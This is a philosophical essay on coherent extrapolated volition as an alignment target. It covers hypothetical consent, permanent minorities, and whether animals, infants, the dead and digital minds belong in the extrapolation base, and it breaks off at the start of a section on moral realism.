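Hypothetical consent is agreement someone has not given but would give under certain conditions. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch starts from cases where it seems to matter. A doctor gives blood to an unconscious patient who would have agreed if she were awake. A state governs citizens who never agreed to its authority but would have if they were rational. A bystander who doesn't speak a walker's language holds the walker back from stepping onto an unstable bridge.

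One objection is that consent is a power that takes effect only when someone uses it. Similarly, a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. Dworkin criticised Rawls's hypothetical social contract on these grounds, arguing that such a contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

Another objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. Fred's better-informed self would agree to the medicine because it would save his life. If his agreement justifies the treatment, then the reason for his agreement justifies it by itself, and the imaginary agreement is unnecessary.

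Enoch combines the two objections into a dilemma. If hypothetical consent is meant to show that Fred's will was involved, it fails, because it shows only that his will would have been involved. If it is meant to show that Fred has good reasons, those reasons are enough without the consent.

Enoch still thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters, because "autonomy" covers two different things we value, which he calls nonalienation and sovereignty. Roughly, a person has nonalienation if their life fits their deep commitments, and sovereignty if they have the final say over it. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. Suppose the unconscious patient belongs to a faith that forbids transfusions. The medical reasons for treating her are the same as for anyone else, but she would refuse, and treating her would go against her deepest commitments, so her hypothetical refusal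 matters. If she were awake and refused, however, a doctor could not replace her answer with a guess about what a wiser version of her would say.

Given this distinction, Fred can complain that he had no say in the resulting life, even if the AI corrects him accurately and that life may suit him well. Enoch holds that an autonomous life is better, other things being equal, and that people live more autonomously the more control they have over their lives, so Fred's lack of control is a loss to him.

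In an emergency the loss may be small. Enoch loosely bases the bridge example on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill adds that if the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, we should warn the walker and then let them decide. So the bystander owes the walker an explanation as soon as an interpreter arrives, and must then let them go.

An AI could treat Fred the same way over short and medium distances, where he could eventually understand the explanation. At long distance he could never understand it, so nobody could give him the explanation that the bystander owes the walker. Yudkowsky partly shares this concern. He can imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason.

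### Who chooses the idealising conditions?

Fred can also ask why the AI should consult this particular version of him. Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that people who think our desires determine what is good for us have trouble answering. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, summarises the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. We change a watch's battery because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong and we would have no such reason to improve it. Similarly, if Fred's desires make things good for him, it is unclear why we should improve his desires. If we improve them so that he will want what is already good for him, then his desires aren't what makes it good.

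This puzzle about the nature of value also matters in practice. If the designers choose the conditions to get the answers they already favour, they are overruling Fred with their own judgment and presenting it as his.

Sobel replies that the point of idealising is to give people an accurate understanding of their options. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense she doesn't want the actual marriage, only the one she falsely imagines. He also compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear the person's palate between samples and vary the order of the flavours. They can see that these steps improve the test without knowing which flavour should win. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

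Sobel's reply works well for Fred and the diamond, but it justifies much less than Yudkowsky wants to include. If Fred became kinder, or matured for decades in other people's company, he would react to his options differently, not just see them more accurately. Calling that an improvement requires a view about what kind of person Fred should be.

Even perfect information may be impossible. Sobel notes that he, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb have all doubted that one person could know what every possible life would be like. He gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who had already had many kisses could no longer find out what each possible kiss would be like as a first.

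In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), Rosati also argues that the improved self's verdicts have authority only if the actual person, thinking clearly in ordinary circumstances, would care what they would want under the idealising conditions. Fred might trust an advisor who knew what was in the boxes, but not one who no longer felt anything for the island.

Yudkowsky proposes a similar safeguard. Before working out what Fred's volition favours, the AI would predict which of his desires he wants it to include, without asking him. Asking him directly would do more for his sovereignty, but it would also let a cult member rule out any conditions under which he would listen to critics. The designers would then have to choose between respecting that refusal and overriding it for the sake of a person he has not yet become.

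Even if everyone agreed on the conditions, Sobel's argument would show only what is good for Fred, not that anyone may force it on him.

### A community that loses every vote

Suppose now that nobody is mistaken. All 100 adults on the island have reflected fully, and the AI has extrapolated their values correctly. Five of them belong to a small religious community. The other 95 bear these five no ill will but disagree with them about everything the island has to decide, including these three matters.

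- **Burial.** The five believe they must bury their dead. The 95 would like everyone to use cremation, mainly because it is tidier.
- **The festival.** The island can afford one festival a year. The 95 want it in summer and the five want it in winter.
- **The reservoir.** The only suitable valley contains the community's shrine. Without a reservoir, the next drought will kill several islanders.

Yudkowsky writes that he might turn out to be one of the 5% of humanity whose philosophies lead to pure libertarianism, and that he would then have thrown away his one chance to free everyone. He responds "the hell with it", because that outcome would be better than being dead.

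That is a generous attitude for someone choosing the procedure, but the five did not choose it. The comparison with death also shows only that the five may do better under this procedure than in a disaster. A different procedure might prevent the same disaster and treat them better.

### Equal counting

Perhaps the five are owed nothing more once the AI has counted their wishes equally with everyone else's. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decisions in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) on the grounds that they give each person's view as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's less. If the five had more influence, the other islanders would have less than their equal share.

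This answer requires an accurate count and nothing afterwards. The five must cremate their dead, go to a summer festival or to none at all, and watch the valley flood.

Equal counting is easier to accept for people who sometimes win. Suppose a new random 60% of voters are on the winning side of each vote. Over 20 votes a typical person wins 12, and the probability of losing all 20 is about one in 91 million. It is then fair to ask people to accept an occasional defeat, because the system usually gives them what they want. The five are also asked to accept defeat, but they don't get that benefit.

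Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majority rule conflicts with political equality, because its defenders overlook the power a voter gains when many others vote the same way. When the island votes 95 to 5, no single voter could change the result by switching sides, so by that measure a voter in the minority and a voter in the majority are equally powerless. But the voter in the majority has 94 others voting the same way. Abizadeh therefore denies that institutions such as federalism, which limit what a national majority can do, depart from democracy.

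Losers in an ordinary democracy can hope to change people's minds. Berlin mentions this as a reason someone might prefer to lose their liberties to an assembly in which they are in the minority. If the extrapolation is correct, the five have no such hope, because the 95 have already considered the best arguments the community could ever give them and still disagree. A procedure that uses fully idealised values therefore tends to make its minorities permanent, unless the values later change for other reasons.

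### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon gives the losers more in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare their complaint against it with each other person's complaint against the alternatives, without adding up different people's complaints.

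In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

The same comparison supports protecting the community's burials. A principle that required cremation would force each of the five to betray their dead, while one that allowed burial would require each of the 95 to put up with a less tidy hillside. So the five can reasonably reject compulsory cremation, and they are entitled to a protected sphere in which the majority has no say.

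The reservoir case has the opposite result, because someone who would die of thirst has a stronger complaint than someone who would lose a shrine. But the five could still reject a principle that let the majority flood the valley without helping them to move or rebuild the shrine.

Missing one winter festival is a small loss, but a principle that gives the majority its way every year leaves each of the five without a festival for life. The five could reasonably ask the island to hold the festival in winter one year in twenty, since each of the 95 would then give up only a twentieth of what they wanted.

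Scanlon's test does not require actual agreement. If one of the five sincerely thought it better for the whole island to die than for anyone to flood the shrine, the test would still overrule him. Because the agreement is imaginary, Enoch's second objection also applies. If the strength of people's complaints settles which principles they could reject, perhaps we should talk only about the complaints. This objection does less damage to Scanlon than to someone who claims the losers have consented, because Scanlon is explaining which reasons we can use to justify ourselves to each other.

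The strength of the complaints is harder to judge. By the community's values, leaving the dead unburied is a terrible wrong, while the majority sees that concern as superstition. Scanlon would assess the complaints using reasons that people in a given position generally have, such as a reason not to be forced to violate one's own religion, rather than either side's full view of the world. This helps the five only if the others agree to describe them as people being forced to violate their religion, rather than as people who dislike fires.

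### Reasons for all reasonable people

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), proposes a less personal test than comparing complaints. He holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. Reasonable citizens are willing to offer each other fair terms and keep them, and they accept that careful people can disagree about religion and the good life.

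The 95 therefore can't ban burial on the grounds that the community is wrong about death, even if it is. Rawls's view would give the five people basic liberties and an explanation in terms they could share. They might accept "we need drinking water" as a reason, but the 95 could not expect them to accept "your shrine isn't holy". Rawls applies this standard mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so the island could still hold its festival every summer.

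Gerald Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) comes closer to giving each person a veto. Gaus argues that a moral rule has authority only if every member of the public, after a moderate amount of good reasoning, would have enough reason to prefer it to having no rule on the subject. The table shows how this applies to burial.

| | Everyone cremates | Everyone buries | No common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
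| The 95 | First choice | Third | Second |
| The five | Third choice | First | Second |

Each side blocks the other's rule, so each family decides for itself. This veto doesn't let people block a rule just because it isn't their first choice. If half the islanders want to drive on the left and half on the right, all of them still prefer either rule to having none, so the losing half can't block the winning rule.

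The reservoir is a harder case because the five prefer no reservoir. Under the same test, they can block it and let their neighbours die. A defender of Gaus could reply that we should instead ask whether the island should have a general power to build public works, which the five might prefer to having no waterworks at all. As with bargaining, the result depends on whether we consider decisions one at a time or together. If the shrine mattered more to the five than everything else, considering the decisions together would not help.

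These theories can avoid some vetoes by limiting whose objections count. Suppose the five wanted to force the whole island to worship at the shrine. Rawls would call that demand unreasonable, and he writes that doctrines that reject basic freedoms should be contained "like war and disease". Jonathan Quong defends a version of this view in "The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens" (2004). He thinks unreasonable citizens should normally keep the rights of citizenship, but that a government may act to stop their ideas from spreading when those ideas threaten basic political values, and need not justify its principles in terms they would accept. On this view, the five would be protected, but the others would no longer owe them a justification.

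It therefore matters a great deal who gets the label, and someone has to decide. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a requirement of acceptability to all qualified people must itself be acceptable to all of them. But he recognises that this is not enough, since a sect could pass the same test by counting only its own members as qualified. Someone has to claim that one definition of "qualified" is correct, not merely that the people who meet it accept it.

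Berlin's warning applies here too. A majority could say that if the five were reasonable they would accept its rules, and then treat their refusal as agreement. It would be more honest for the majority to admit that the five have refused and that it is going ahead anyway.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling bring this debate to AI in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), whose subtitle describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that developers must be able to justify an AI's behaviour to the other people it affects, as well as making it follow the user's intentions. Since these people disagree about values, Gabriel and Keeling would align AI with principles that come from a fair process. This would let the five claim a right to bury their dead without first showing that their wish outweighs everyone else's, but much depends on the process, since the five would still lose a simple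 majority vote.

### Why permanent losers have a special complaint

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a democracy has less authority when it contains a persistent minority. He bases democracy's authority on public equality, which a democratic assembly achieves by giving each person an equal say. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he explains that the same principle supports liberal rights and an economic minimum. An assembly that took away someone's basic rights would violate the principle that gives it authority.

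The five might keep all these rights and still lose every vote. Christiano also discusses this problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, where he distinguishes it from majority tyranny. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well, but by its own idea of good treatment, which the minority never shares. For example, the 95 might spend generously on crematoria for the five, who don't consider this good treatment.

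If democratic authority is weaker for permanent losers, some laws may not bind them. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that its subjects have no moral duty to obey. Some laws that would otherwise fall into this category might bind the 95 because they were made democratically, but still not bind the five.

Some writers would give such minorities a better hearing. Su (2019) argues that a fair political system should be able to justify itself even to its constant losers, and proposes thinking about them in terms of deliberative power. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, asks how institutions can enable minorities to have their interests heard. These are good proposals for real countries, where majorities often ignore minorities without having listened to them, but they can't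 do much for the five, because the 95 have already listened and reflected.

The five need some control over results. The island could hold a winter festival one year in twenty, or let the community run its own part of the island. It could also give them the final decision on one matter in twenty. But if they picked the matter, they would probably pick the reservoir, and other people would die so that the five could have their fair share.

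Permanent losers may also have views that should lose. Five islanders who wanted to torture children would lose every vote, and nobody should let them win one vote in twenty. Christiano can explain why, since the equality that gives the islanders a say also gives the children rights. So repeated losses support a minority's claim to more influence only on matters where it could win without violating anyone's rights.

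### Where the answers conflict

The table shows what the five would probably get under each view.

| | Burial | Festival | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | Everyone cremates | Always in summer | Built |
| Scanlon | The five may bury their dead | In winter one year in twenty | Built, with help for the shrine |
| Rawls | The five may bury their dead | Always in summer | Built, for reasons the five could share |
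| Gaus | Each family decides | No compulsory festival | Blocked, if considered alone |
| Christiano | The five may bury their dead | In winter one year in twenty | Built, with more say for the five elsewhere |

All the rules except equal counting protect the burials, since this burdens the majority so little. They give different results for the other two decisions. A more generous rule would let anyone who loses block the decision, but this would stop almost every proposal. If each of the 100 islanders independently had a 5% chance of strongly objecting to a proposal, only about 0.6% of proposals would pass, and with eight billion people practically none would.

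Blocking a proposal also creates losers. The people who would die in the drought would want to veto the community's veto, so a workable veto has to be limited to certain subjects. The protected sphere for burials does this by giving the five control over a matter that mostly concerns themselves. It resembles the influence over preferences about oneself that Cederborg calls for in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*.

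Letting the community leave would settle the first two disputes. The five could move to the far end of the island, bury their dead and feast in winter. But they could not take the valley with them, and how much a right to leave helps them depends on where they can go. If one AI governed the whole world by the majority's wishes, there would be nowhere else to go unless it set a place aside. The members would also need a right to leave the community. Otherwise, a daughter who wanted cremation would still be bound by a majority, this time the community's own.

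The majority could compensate the five for the valley. Suppose each of the 95 gains 10 units from the reservoir and each of the five loses 50. The total gain is 950 and the total loss is 250. If each of the 95 gave up about 2.6 units to compensate the five, the five would be no worse off and everyone else would still gain about 7.4. This requires a common scale for everyone's gains and losses, and it assumes that something could make up for the shrine. The five might say that nothing could, and regard the compensation as a bribe. The majority could then still offer help without asking them to agree that it made up for their loss.

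Berlin makes a similar point about liberty. Giving up freedom for the sake of justice or peace may be worthwhile, but he thinks it is confused to say that the person's freedom has increased in some other form. Likewise, the majority should not tell the five that they have gained a deeper kind of respect by losing their valley.

An honest explanation would tell the five that they had made no mistake and that other people needed the water. CEV might not give them even this, because Yudkowsky doesn't want it to argue with people or show them its reasoning. He also says that moral responsibility for particular choices within a CEV would be hard to trace, because perhaps no human intended them. He holds the organisation that builds the system, and its donors, responsible for the overall fact that things get fixed. That may satisfy someone whose disease the AI has cured, but the five would have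 lost their shrine without learning why, and they could ask only the people who built the system.

Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that when two moral claims conflict, acting on the stronger one does not make the other disappear, and that regret is often the right response to the claim we failed to meet. On the island, this regret could change what people do. If the 95 thought they still owed the five something, they would build the smallest reservoir that could get everyone through a drought, and drain the valley if someone found water elsewhere. Equal counting would give them no reason to do either, because on that view they owed the five nothing more once they had counted the votes.

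## Should children, animals, the dead and artificial minds be counted?

The AI counted the wishes of the five islanders who lost their valley, but not those of the deer that live there or the ancestors who lie beside the shrine. The AI's designers must choose the extrapolation base, the beings whose wishes it will count, before it consults anyone.

Beings outside the base get only as much protection as somebody inside it wants to give them. Suppose the reservoir would reduce the deer's welfare by 2,000 units and raise the islanders' by 1,000. An AI that added up everyone's welfare, including the deer's, would leave the valley alone. An AI that counted only people's wishes would flood it if the islanders' concern for the deer were worth 300 units but not if it were worth 1,200, even though flooding would harm the deer equally in both cases.

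### Yudkowsky's case for living humans

Yudkowsky would extrapolate all living humans and no other mammals. In the Arbital article he gives three reasons.

- **Humans can add animals later.** People who think that animals matter could be wrong, and a base that includes animals might make the mistake permanent. If they are right, extrapolated humanity will see this and act on it. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky suggests that an extrapolated majority could decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.
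- **Extrapolated animals might want terrible things.** They might outvote humanity and choose a world in which they become god-emperors and rule over other, suffering animals.
- **Living people are a natural point of agreement.** Some people don't care about animals, and they might fight a project that built in the opposite view. "Everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Anyone who wants to protect animals can then spend some of their own influence on it, and Yudkowsky thinks it is fair to ask them to.

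Yudkowsky points out that the first two reasons would also justify extrapolating only the project's contributors. Including everyone else might be a mistake, and if it weren't, the contributors' extrapolated wishes would correct the omission. Other people's extrapolated wishes might also contain some horror. He handles that danger with the contributor check, then asks why the designers shouldn't first try a CEV that includes animals, with a similar check. He answers that animals aren't sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead, or likely to get angry about being left out.

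So his case against counting animals depends on needing agreement among people who could cause trouble. But he doesn't apply that standard to humans, because he includes very young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, although they can't support or oppose anything. He gives four reasons for including them: ignoring powerless living people would be the act of a jerk, they will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. Deer are also powerless and will live in that future, and many people would take offence on behalf of their dogs. Only simplicity clearly favours stopping at humans, and a simple boundary can still be unfair.

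The boundary may also be less obvious than Yudkowsky hopes. A commenter on the article imagines five people with different proposals. Alice would give every living person equal weight, and Bob would include every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weights based on current influence. Dennis wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these proposals is obvious enough to end the argument.

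Relying on humans to add animals later works if people neglect animals by mistake, but not if fully informed people still don't care about them. Yudkowsky replies that if our extrapolated wishes don't favour including animals, then including them wasn't right. But he also holds that what a person means by "right" depends on that person's own extrapolated wishes. By that standard, an activist who would still want to include animals after full reflection isn't mistaken, even though the majority has outvoted her.

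### Infants

Infants are in Yudkowsky's base, but their extrapolated wishes are hard to determine. Suppose Gita has a six-month-old daughter, Ida. If the AI extrapolates only from Ida's present mind, the result may never resemble a human adult. If it predicts what the adult Ida would want, the answer depends on who brings her up. Gita's household might raise a woman who wants medicine, and the religious community might raise one who wants the shrine. Ida's vote then partly repeats the views of whoever raises her, so a couple with eight children has more influence than a couple with none.

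Yudkowsky would let humanity as a whole decide what to do about such minds. He suggests that people might define a range of acceptable starting points and require any mind outside it to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further. He raises the same question about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. If the AI extrapolated them separately, they might not want what others would call a rescue. With Alzheimer's, unlike infancy, an AI could consult the values the person held before the illness.

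The AI could protect Ida's growth and wait to take her vote until she has views of her own. That works for decisions that can wait 18 years. But if the islanders must choose now how an AI will run the world forever, someone has to guess what she would want or speak for her.

### The dead

Yudkowsky admits that dead people's extrapolated wishes would probably be less alien than those of any other group he leaves out. Some dead people, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, also contributed to the human project. He still prefers to start with the living, because the boundary is simple and dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard can't rebuke us for leaving them out. A supermajority of the living could add Szilard later if they thought it just.

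The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so the dead outnumber the living by more than 13 to 1. If the dead had equal votes, they would win any dispute in which they largely agreed. The AI would also have to invent most of their wishes. It could study a living person's brain, but almost everyone who has died left no record of what they thought.

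The living can respect the dead without giving them votes. Suppose Fred's grandmother asked for a grave beside the shrine, and also wanted nobody on the island to marry outside the faith. Her first wish is about her own body, and the living would honour it if they followed a rule of keeping promises to the dead. Her second is an external preference, meaning one about how other people live, and her grandchildren can reasonably ignore it.

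### Moret's wider base

Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), proposes a version of CEV that extrapolates the preferences of every sentient being, meaning every being whose experiences feel good or bad to it. He begins with two absurd proposals, to extrapolate only the preferences of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, or only those of men. On reflection, the chief executive or the men might decide to treat everyone else fairly, but they might not, and nobody else should accept that risk if more people's preferences could be included. Moret argues that animals are in the same position when we extrapolate only human preferences.

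He thinks the risk to animals is greater, because people tend to care less about beings unlike them. He cites factory farming, which causes immense suffering for the small benefit of eating meat. The harm could also be much larger. A powerful civilisation that disregarded other sentient beings might spread wild animals to other planets, or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and wild animals would keep breeding on their own, whereas human victims would try to escape or take control.

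Moret proposes that the AI build a detailed model of a squirrel's mind and then give the model, not the real squirrel, more knowledge and more time to think. He argues that if this is possible for humans, it is probably possible for simpler minds, since every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. A squirrel can't reflect on its values, but people can't work out their own fully extrapolated wishes either, and in both cases the model would have abilities that the original lacks.

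The difference between Fred and a squirrel is greater than that reply implies. When Fred learns new facts, his existing values guide how he interprets them. A squirrel has no views about justice or government, so the designers would have to supply most of the improved squirrel's opinions about them. Another design could produce an improved squirrel with the opposite opinions. A short extrapolation is more reliable, because a squirrel that knew about the cat behind the tree would surely want to avoid it. But short extrapolations show only what is good for squirrels, not how they would want to run the world.

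Moret also answers the worry that extrapolated predators would want something terrible. He replies that their victims would be in the base too, and that the wish not to suffer intensely is probably among the strongest any sentient being can have. This is a good reply when the danger is mass torture, but it doesn't cover painless disasters. In 2022, Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. If ants are sentient and each ant's preferences get a millionth of the weight of a person's, ants together outweigh humanity by 2.5 to 1. Extrapolated ants might prefer a world without people, and humanity could come to a painless end. Moret's AI would first look for something that all sentient beings could agree on, so humans' opposition would count. But if the two sides couldn't agree, the outcome might depend on their relative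 weights.

He also recognises that an AI that valued digital minds might create a great many and fail to notice that they were suffering. People who opposed a wider base might also react so strongly that trying to introduce one left animals worse off. He therefore concludes only that there are very strong reasons to prefer the wider base, and that other reasons could outweigh them.

Most people would probably vote against Moret's proposal, and he considers the objection that this makes it undemocratic. He replies that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to have their interests represented, and that an AI would affect all sentient beings. But someone else can represent an animal's interests, so this principle doesn't require extrapolating the animal's own preferences.

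### Speaking for animals

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens, and that wild animals should have something like sovereignty over their own territories. In their view, citizens don't need to be able to debate politics. People with severe intellectual disabilities can show what they want to someone who knows them well, and that person can help turn it into a political claim. Donaldson and Kymlicka think domesticated animals can take part in a similar way. A goatherd might notice that the goats crowd under the few trees on the common in summer, and argue for planting more.

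A proxy of this kind has an advantage over the activists in Yudkowsky's scheme. An activist who bargains on behalf of animals uses up influence she might want for something else. A proxy has a separate share of influence and a duty to use it for the animals.

Under the parliamentary model, even a small share of the delegates could have a lot of influence. Goats have no interest in whether the islanders move the temple, so their delegates could trade every vote on the temple for more shade. The worshippers might resent losing their temple because of such a trade. The islanders could let the goats' delegates vote only on matters that affect goats, but then the delegates would have little to trade.

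Someone must also choose the proxies. A farmer, a vet and an activist might describe the goats' interests differently, and the goats can't correct a proxy who misunderstands them. Researchers can test some claims by experiment. If a proxy says that goats prefer shade to extra food, they can offer the goats both and see which they choose. Experiments are less useful for deciding whether the island should keep its wolves, because removing them would help the deer but not the wolves.

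### Comparing people with rats

A proxy can report what an animal wants, but the islanders still have to decide how much it matters. This is a harder version of the interpersonal comparison that Fred and his neighbours faced. Suppose 100 islanders want to poison 10,000 rats to protect their grain. Each person would gain 5 units of welfare, and each rat would lose 20 units on a scale from the worst to the best that a rat can feel. Researchers call the distance between those extremes a welfare range. If a rat's range is a fraction *r* of a human's, the rats lose

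10,000 × 20 × *r* = 200,000*r*

in human units. The people gain 500, so the poisoning lowers total welfare if *r* is more than 1/400.

The result can depend on numbers that nobody can measure directly. In Bob Fischer's *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), researchers at Rethink Priorities estimate welfare ranges from traits that may be connected with how intensely an animal can feel. Their estimates are very uncertain. It is also uncertain whether some animals feel anything, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo has proposed multiplying the value a being would have if it were sentient by the probability that it is. If *r* is 1/100, the rats' loss is 2,000 and the islanders should not use the poison. If there is also only a 10% chance that rats are sentient, the expected loss falls to 200 and they should use it.

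Extrapolation makes the weights harder to choose. An improved rat that could think about the distant future might care about it as strongly as Gita does. If the AI gives each improved rat a person's weight, 10,000 rats can outvote the whole island. If it gives them an ordinary rat's weight, it needs a reason to consider their improved opinions but ignore how strongly they hold them.

### Artificial minds and copies

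As far as anyone knows, no artificial minds that clearly matter morally exist yet. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines one called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma would seem to have the same interest in politics as other adults, but she can't vote or own property, and her makers don't let her develop political views. They look after her well-being when doing so benefits them. If Emma existed, it would be hard to justify leaving her out of the base while including Ida, who has no political views.

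In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls's view that citizens count as full and equal members of society because they have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without being sentient, although they don't think current systems have them. Emma might therefore pass this test even if she couldn't feel anything, although Moret's base would then leave her out. Deer would fail the test. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour treating artificial persons as persons while rethinking what artificial persons and humans owe each other, partly because the two would differ in personal identity and in what they need to continue existing.

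Counting artificial minds creates a problem because, unlike deer, they could quickly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that digital minds could reproduce as fast as someone can supply the hardware. If one mind doubled every hour, there would be about 8.6 billion copies after 33 hours, more than the number of humans alive.

A much smaller increase can change a vote. Suppose 60 islanders want to preserve the forest and 40, including Hal, want to cut it down. Hal moves his mind onto a computer and makes 30 copies, so there are now 31 Hals. Later, ten of them change their minds.

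| | Preserve the forest | Cut it down |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 60 | 40 |
| 31 Hals, one vote each | 60 | 70 |
| 31 Hals, sharing one vote | 60 | 40 |
| Ten Hals change their minds, one vote each | 70 | 60 |
| Ten Hals change their minds, sharing one vote | 60.3 | 39.7 |

If every copy gets a vote, Hal can win without persuading anyone, and his opponents have a reason to copy themselves too. Whoever owns the most computers will then control the island. If the copies share one vote, he gains nothing by copying himself. But a copy who has spent 20 years apart from the others, with his own friends and beliefs, could fairly complain that he has only 1/31 of a vote.

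At some point the copies seem to become different people, but it is hard to say when. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether even an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists parallel instances of one program among the reasons digital minds may be hard to count.

Normalising everyone's utilities doesn't solve this, because each copy still gets an equal say. Shulman and Bostrom add that such methods might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Bargaining with fixed weights works better. If the 31 Hals share the weight Hal had before he copied himself, copying doesn't help them, just as it made no difference whether the 20 tree-planters bargained as one party or separately. The islanders would need to fix the weights before anyone made copies, then decide how new minds could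 earn a share.

Scanlon's approach is also hard to exploit by copying, because it compares individual complaints without adding them up. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for seeming to confuse one being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. The difference matters for Scanlon's approach because a million copies of Hal would each have a complaint no stronger than Hal's, but a single mind that could suffer far more intensely than any human might have a stronger one.

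Moret foresees another way to manipulate the count. An AI that tried to satisfy all the beings that would exist after it acted could create a huge number of minds that were very easy to please, such as the one Shulman and Bostrom imagine, which wants only for someone to press a red button once. Moret would therefore have the AI count only beings that already exist, and add new ones as they appear. The existing beings would foresee what the newcomers wanted and could choose not to create them. This rule stops the AI from creating voters to make its own job easier, but a majority could still approve 1,000 new minds that share its views to ensure that it never loses.

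### Counting, proxies and fixed rules

Designers can count a being's own wishes, appoint a proxy for it, or protect it with a fixed rule. They can make different choices for different beings.

| | Count its wishes | Appoint a proxy | Protect it by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida, the infant | Her wishes depend on who raises her | Her parents may vote for themselves | She can grow up, but has no say yet |
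| The dead | They outnumber the living, and the AI must invent most of their wishes | Their descendants may disagree | The living keep promises to them |
| Deer | The designers supply most of their opinions | The result depends on who speaks for them | They are safe from the worst treatment, with no say |
| Emma | She has a say, but her copies need a limit | Someone else speaks for a person who can speak | She is safe but disenfranchised |

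A fixed rule can protect beings even when nobody knows how to weigh their interests. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's principle that if there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for it without considering which precautions would be proportionate. The islanders could follow this principle without deciding how many ants equal one person. For digital people, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. That is a reason to protect digital people from harm before deciding how many votes they should have.

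People who write fixed rules can forget something important. Yudkowsky argues that people care about hundreds of things, and that an AI built to pursue a short list of principles would sacrifice everything not on the list. An AI whose goal was to minimise animal suffering might painlessly kill every wild animal. A rule that only forbids the AI to cause severe suffering is safer, because it gives the AI no reason to kill them. This rule would not stop wolves from eating deer, which some people would consider a serious omission, but humans could still decide to do more.

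Such a rule would impose a moral view on people who don't care about animals, which Yudkowsky wants to avoid. But his own plan for protecting animals relies on most people having little to gain from hurting them. If he is right about that, people would lose little under the rule. Animals would need the rule more if people had a lot to gain from hurting them, because his plan would then protect them less.

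It makes most sense to count beings that have views about how to live together, which would include Emma if she existed. Proxies suit beings that have interests but no such views. A basic rule against severe harm could cover every being that may be sentient. If an extrapolated majority later made chimpanzees citizens, someone would probably still have to speak for them. The rule would protect them until then, and would continue to protect them if the majority never made them citizens.

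## Can a community owe moral standing to others whose reflection ends elsewhere?

Unlike deer and infants, another intelligent species might have opinions about how everyone should live, as well considered as ours but completely different. Suppose a ship brings such a species, the Selk, to Fred's island. The island has only one spring, and its water contains a mineral that dulls pain. After full reflection, all the islanders want to leave the mineral in because they think pain is bad, while all the Selk want to filter it out because they think a life with dulled pain is hardly worth living.

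The islanders and the Selk both have to drink the water. Each is a reflective community, meaning a group whose members would reach much the same values by reflecting together. Neither has made a factual or logical mistake, and neither would change its mind after hearing every argument the other could give.

### Is one of them wrong?

A moral realist thinks that at least one of the two communities, the islanders or the Selk, is mistaken. *Morality Is Objective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains realism as the idea that there are things you should or shouldn't do, whatever anyone thinks about them. If there is such a fact about the spring, at least one community has missed it, even though both got everything else right.

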